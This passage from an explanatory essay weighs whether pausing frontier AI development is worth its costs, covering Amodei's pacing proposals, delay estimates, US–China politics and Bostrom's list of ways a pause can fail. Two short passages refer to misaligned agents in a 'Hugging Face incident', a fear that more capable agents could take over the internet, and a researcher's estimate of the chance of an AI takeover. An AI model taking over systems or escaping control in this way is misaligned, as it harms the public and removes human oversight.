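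Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei had proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would try 14 days voluntarily. The table gives Lifland's median estimates of the delay if companies applied the rule throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI automates nearly all office work |
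|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

These figures come from one model and have very wide ranges. Both the safety benefit of a pause and the lives lost to it depend on how far it postpones AGI, which may be much less than the length of the pause. If Anthropic's six-week pause postpones AGI by three days, it would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by about 0.007 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today.

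### The case for a year or two

Amodei wants to gain much more time than that. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, so it is improving much faster than before. (METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.) Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

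He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't carry out long plans or significantly deceive people, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Today's models can do these things, and researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he suggests for the time, including more testing and research into what happens inside AI models.

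His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, and governments would then seek agreement with countries such as China. He links to an open letter with the same name as the plan, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei doesn't say how large the risk is or how much a delay would reduce it. For people alive today, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points. Safety work would have to remove about a twelfth of the risk if it is 20%, but four fifths if it is 2%, which would be hard to do in two years. So his argument is much stronger for someone who thinks AI is very dangerous.

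In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices by developers and governments can make the risk very small. But he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because the benefits are so great. So he denies premise 1 of the argument for speed but accepts that delay has drawbacks. He leads a company that profits from building AI, which is a reason to look for evidence beyond his confidence.

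*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting, without argument, that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. They disagree about whether the same approach will work for superintelligence, and experiments on today's models can't settle that.

Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are needed, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence. Two years would be especially inadequate if some of the work has to be done in sequence, because the essential part might still be unfinished.

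Another safety researcher guessed that there would be about a 20% chance of an AI takeover if Anthropic had a three-month lead, and a substantially lower chance if it had two or three years and used them well. If "substantially lower" means 10%, the extra time reduces the risk by more than four points a year. That is well above the threshold of 0.8 points, but only just above the threshold of four that might apply to people alive today if most takeovers left them unharmed. Like McAleese's estimate, this is a personal judgement, and experts still disagree about the most important number in the models.

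### Who would have to agree

American companies may not be able to slow down for two years on their own. According to WPXI, Amodei said they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies. A slowdown longer than their lead requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or because others hold it back.

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety and also to restrict its access to advanced chips, two aims that may conflict. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook", and a Chinese newspaper called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. President Trump rejected a slowdown as well, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei.

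The two governments have since taken smaller steps. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes both a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that encourages independent evaluation. Neither commits anyone to developing AI more slowly.

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

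### How a pause can fail

A pause might not achieve what its supporters hope. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits.

AI development might continue out of sight during a pause. Developers might move to less cooperative countries or go underground, leaving the least careful developers in the lead. A ban with an exception for national security could push research into the military, where it would focus more on weapons and have less public oversight. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.

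Another danger is that an overhang of chips and algorithms builds up during the pause and lets AI leap ahead when the pause ends. Society would then have no experience with the systems in between. In an extreme case, the pause might last until ordinary home computers could run dangerous AI, and nobody could control it. Anthropic's delay is a mild example of this, since much of the research that continues will still be useful in January.

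A pause could also make later caution harder. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If people ignore the warnings and no disaster follows, those who gave them lose credibility. Rushed laws might create paperwork without reducing the danger. Companies might unite to play down the risk, and some campaigners might turn to violence, making sensible discussion impossible.

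Talk of a pause might also convince governments that AI is decisive and intensify their rivalry. The Chinese and American reactions to Amodei suggest that this concern is realistic. A pause might cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another. It would prolong the danger from existing AI and from other threats that better AI might reduce. Enforcing it could require a surveillance system that outlasts its purpose. A temporary halt might also become a permanent ban, so nobody would ever receive the benefits of AI.

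How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause by using up its own lead. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of bureaucracy and military secrecy. A worldwide ban with strict inspection might prevent secret military work, but it is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom also suggests that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, both might stop large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that they had stopped.

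Bostrom gives no probabilities for the concerns he lists, and he notes that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short and too narrow to test most of those concerns.

### When waiting raises the risk

Premise 1 says only that waiting doesn't lower the catastrophe probability. Bostrom's list is a reminder that waiting might increase it. Suppose a year's delay has a chance *s* of going well and lowering the risk by *a* percentage points. Otherwise, it goes badly and raises the risk by *b* points. The expected fall in risk is

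*s* × *a* − (1 − *s*) × *b*.

If the delay is equally likely to lower the risk by two points or raise it by three, it raises the risk by half a point on average. The table shows how likely the delay has to be to succeed if success lowers the risk by two points. The last column uses the threshold of 0.8 points a year.

| Rise in risk if the delay goes badly | Chance of going well needed to lower the risk on average | Chance needed to be worthwhile for people alive today |
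|---|---|---|
| None | Any chance above zero | 40% |
| 1 point | 33% | 60% |
| 3 points | 60% | 76% |
| 6 points | 75% | 85% |

The middle column matters most to someone who counts a vast future population, because the galaxies lost to a year's delay are negligible. Even a large benefit for future generations can't justify a pause that makes catastrophe more likely.

If safety work is useless and nothing else improves during the delay, *a* is zero. Waiting then can't make AGI safer and may make it more dangerous, which strengthens the argument for speed if today's risk is acceptable. If the risk is already too high and is expected to rise, that is a reason never to launch AGI, though a less careful developer might launch it anyway.

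A plan that people can change is safer than a fixed one. Lifland's proposal allows for change by ending the pause if China keeps racing. But ending a pause early can't always undo the harm. People may not discover a secret project in time, and the chips that piled up during the pause will still be there.
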